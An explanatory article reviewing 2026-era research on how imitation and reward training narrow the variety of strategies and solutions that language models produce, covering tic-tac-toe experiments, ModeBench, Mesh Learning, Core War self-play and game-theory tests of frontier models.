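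The model learned from one of two sets of examples, one giving a single best move for each position and the other giving every best move. Both sets had the same positions and the same number of examples. A position with three best moves normally appeared three times in each set, with the same move repeated in the first and a different move each time in the second. Each set also had a version in which the examples included reasoning about every legal move before giving the chosen one.

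Sha and colleagues then had each model choose a move eight times in each of 200 positions per game, and measured variety by the entropy of its choices. Reasoning before moving lowered the entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, the choices had almost no variety even without reasoning. Reasoning substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe.

Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because a better player has to stop choosing bad moves. If k of the n legal moves are best, and a player picks one of those k with probability p, the entropy in bits can be at most

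h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose three of six legal moves are best. A player who is right 80% of the time can have an entropy of up to 2.31 bits, which is an effective number of 4.9 moves. A player who is always right can still use all three best moves equally, for 1.58 bits. Going from three moves to one is a loss of variety that accuracy doesn't require.

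Models trained on single moves fell well below this limit. Most of the drop came in the first few passes through the examples, before the models were very accurate. Those that also reasoned before choosing a move almost always repeated the same one. Eight choices per position are too few to measure entropy well, and a player who chose evenly among three moves would score about 1.4 bits on average instead of 1.58. This error could explain a small part of the gap, but not an entropy close to zero.

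Much of the loss of variety comes from the training examples. The single-move set always used the first best move on the solver's list, so a model that imitated it perfectly would have no variety. AlphaStar's imitation network, by contrast, learned from many people's games and could play many strategies.

But the examples can't explain why reasoning also narrowed the model's choices before any of this training. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and that reasoning strengthens that preference, though they did not test this directly.

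Training on all the best moves preserved much more variety. When the model also reasoned first, it was about as accurate on familiar positions as the single-move model. Without reasoning, it was often less accurate.

Adding randomness afterwards did little to restore the lost variety. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.3 increased the entropy of the original model's play by 1.21, but the single-move model's by only 0.15.

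A model can also lose variety without further training. Sha and colleagues used an automated search to find better instructions for the original model. With the new instructions, the model played 6 different games in 200 against a simple opponent, down from 96. It played better than before but was still weaker than a program that looks one move ahead.

### Why equal rewards favour the commonest solution

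Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem several times, a checker marks the attempts right or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A correct solution earns the same reward whether the model has produced it many times before or has just discovered it.

Equal rewards might seem to leave the mix of correct solutions unchanged. Under the replicator equation, two strategies that earn the same do keep the same ratio. But a common solution appears in more of the model's attempts, so training reinforces it more often. In the simplest model of this process, each solution has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of two correct solutions and P is the overall accuracy, then

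d ln(x₁/x₂)/dt = (x₁ − x₂)(1 − P)

The more common correct solution makes up a growing share of the correct answers, though that share grows more slowly as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 30% of the time, another 20%, and wrong answers the other 50%. The first solution starts as 60% of the correct answers and makes up more than 80% by the time the model is 99% accurate.

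d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, explain the loss of variety by the same kind of feedback. They built a set of problems called ModeBench, whose checker identifies which correct solution a model has found. One task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, which usually has several valid answers.

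After Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, was trained with three reward methods on five kinds of problem, the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model originally solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way, but as few as 22 after training with one of the methods.

The loss is also hard to reverse. Once a solution becomes rare in the model's attempts, training has few chances to reinforce it. Populations that learn by copying have the same difficulty recovering a strategy that nobody uses.

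As a remedy, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose storing one example of each different correct solution the model finds and rehearsing all of them equally. In a model with half a billion parameters, this nearly doubled the effective number of correct solutions compared with a standard method. The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by 90%. Rehearsal can preserve only solutions the model has already found.

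### When accuracy collapses too

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, connect the loss of variety with a more serious failure, an abrupt drop in accuracy. They trained small models with five standard reward methods and tested them on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American school students. With every method, accuracy rose for a while before it dropped.

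In their explanation, two attempts at a problem count as the same strategy if training on one makes the other more likely and training on other attempts affects both similarly. On a set of mathematics problems, groups formed this way largely matched solution methods a person would recognise.

One theorem states that, under certain assumptions, reward training concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. Another states that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to be accurate across a varied set of problems. If training leaves the model with fewer, it can't stay accurate across that set.

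The second theorem gives the minimum only up to an unspecified constant, so it can't predict when accuracy will fall. It also assumes that different problems rarely share an answer. This isn't true of GPQA, a science test with four answer choices per question, which Huang and colleagues report as an exception to the pattern.

Narrowing doesn't always do this kind of damage. In the ModeBench experiments, variety fell while accuracy held steady or improved. The training may have been too short to cause a collapse, or those problems may require fewer alternatives.

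To prevent the collapse, Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning. Another language model first suggests four methods for each training problem, without solving it, and the model in training tries all four. A penalty then compares how much more likely each method has become since training began. It holds back methods that account for more than a quarter of the total growth and boosts those that account for less, but all four can still improve together. In tests, the trained model suggests its own method.

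The table gives the average accuracy over four attempts. The fourth column covers models that received the suggested methods but not the penalty.

| Model and test | Before reward training | Best standard method | Best with suggestions only | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | 13.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 62.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 13.7% | 45.8% | 43.7% | 47.9% |
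| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2026 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 64.8% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 13.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 36.7% |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME 2026, amounts to only about four of the test's 30 problems. But Mesh Learning also came first in every other row, and it improved a third small model and performance on coding problems. Suggestions alone made little difference, so the penalty seems to matter.

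The choice of training problems may matter as much as the reward. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the narrowing to continued training on problems the model can already solve. When they trained only on problems where all of the model's attempts had failed, the model became more likely than the original to produce at least one correct answer in 256 attempts on difficult tests. Reward training therefore doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

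### Programs that fight in Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, short programs called warriors run in the same computer memory, each written to make the others crash. A warrior might copy itself to many places or scatter instructions that stop any opponent that runs them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to write and modify warriors.

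Each round of the method searches for a warrior that does well in a battle against all the previous winners at once. The search sorts candidates into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one in each cell. A warrior with an unusual style can therefore survive even if it is weak, and later versions may improve on it.

A single round produces specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran one search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the programs could beat 89% of those warriors, but each one could beat or tie only 28% on average.

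The winners became more general with more rounds. In 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior, the winners of later rounds could beat or tie a steadily larger average share of 317 human-written warriors. One of the strongest winners beat 80% of them and tied another 4%.

Over the rounds, winners from different runs became more similar in behaviour, while their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues measured a warrior's behaviour by its results against each of the 317 opponents. To compare code, they used a program that turns text into lists of numbers. The convergence in behaviour was weak and did not appear in every run. If the fitted trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

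Improvement alone could explain some of this convergence. Two unrelated warriors that each beat 50% of their opponents would, on average, get the same result against 50% of them. If each beat 80%, they would get the same result against 68%. Similar results therefore don't prove that the warriors use similar tactics.

Searching against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest one also reduced the cycling common in ordinary self-play, cutting the number of rock–paper–scissors cycles by 77%. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so all candidates competed for one place, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. So variety within each search helped it find the strong warriors whose results were becoming more alike.

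### Searching for varied strategies as code

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, made variety an explicit goal. In their main game, Car Tag, a fast pursuer that turns slowly chases a slower evader that can turn instantly. GPT-4o wrote the strategies for both sides as computer code, using one of three methods:

- Ordinary self-play keeps one strategy per side and tries to improve it against the other.
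- Novelty search asks for something different from existing strategies and keeps it if it is new, however badly it plays.
- Quality-diversity search also keeps new strategies, but if a strategy resembles an existing one, only the better of the two survives.

For comparison, a fourth version asked GPT-4o for new strategies without showing it any results.

To measure variety, Dharna and colleagues placed every strategy on a map of 625 cells according to its code. Novelty search covered much of the map but found few strong strategies, while ordinary self-play found strong ones in a smaller area. Quality-diversity search had the best combined score, and its strategies ranged from simple rules to programs that search ahead or predict the opponent's path.

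But the best strategies from the different methods did not differ significantly in strength. Even the version without feedback produced good pursuers, probably because GPT-4o had already learned about chasing problems from textbooks and published code. In a second game, where one side tries to obtain a secret that the other guards, quality-diversity search had a significantly better combined score than the other methods.

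The map may make the strategies look more different than they are in play, because the Core War winners had equally varied code even as their results converged. Dharna and colleagues show Car Tag strategies following visibly different paths, but their measure of variety doesn't use those paths.

### Tests on frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also gave ModeBench to seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. In four of the five kinds of problem, these models solved nearly everything within eight attempts. Yet the effective number of correct solutions, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares, averaged between 1.17 and 1.47.

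At the hardest level these models faced, GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the networks correctly in all 1,024 attempts. Two of its answers to the same problem matched 95% of the time, whereas they would have matched about 19% of the time if it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings. It produced an average of only 1.7 different colourings in 512 attempts per problem.

These results show that the narrowing also occurs in larger models. They include no measurements from before reward training, so they can't establish whether that training caused it.

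The models did not all produce the same solutions. For each of the 21 possible pairs of models, four answers from each contained more distinct solutions than the average number in eight answers from just one of the two. Asking a second model may therefore yield more alternatives than asking the same one again.

Reasoning also had less consistent effects than in the tic-tac-toe experiment. Two correct answers from Grok 4.3 differed 15% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 36% with it off. Reasoning also made Kimi K3's answers less varied, but by a smaller amount. It hardly changed the variety of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, and it made GPT-5.6 Sol's answers more varied, so that they differed 23% of the time instead of 15%.

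An opponent can exploit predictable answers. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, play 50 newly generated betting games. In the 27 games the researchers could solve, the five frontier models tested broke even against an equilibrium player. This alone doesn't show that the models were hard to exploit, since someone who always chooses Rock also breaks even against an equilibrium player in rock–paper–scissors.

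The models usually did not mix their moves as an equilibrium player would, and the strongest almost always made the same choice in the same situation. An opponent who knew a top model's habits could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal. But that estimate assumes the model plays the rest of its moves at equilibrium, so an opponent who exploited all its habits at once might gain more. The tournament did not test this, because every match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones.

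In these games, models of similar strength agreed more often than models from the same company. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a related pattern in Colonel Blotto, where the three highest-rated entrants wrote very similar responses and weaker entrants' responses differed more. Similar wording doesn't prove that the top entrants divided their budgets alike, and a good Blotto player should mix many allocations.

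*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies came close to the theoretical predictions in competitive games but varied widely in how much they cooperated. Differences between companies explained more of this variation than differences in model size, generation or reasoning ability. One plausible reason is that competitive games often have an answer that any strong model can work out, while cooperative games may have several reasonable ones. A company's training habits can then decide which one its models choose, much as chance decided which way the Overcooked programs went around the kitchen.

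In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) also found large differences among seven models in a simulated race between AI companies. Each player chose repeatedly between slow, safe development and faster, riskier development. Models that took risks equally often could still respond differently to an opponent's choices or to falling behind. Some changed their choices when the researchers presented the same rules in another form, so part of a model's apparent strategy may depend on the wording.
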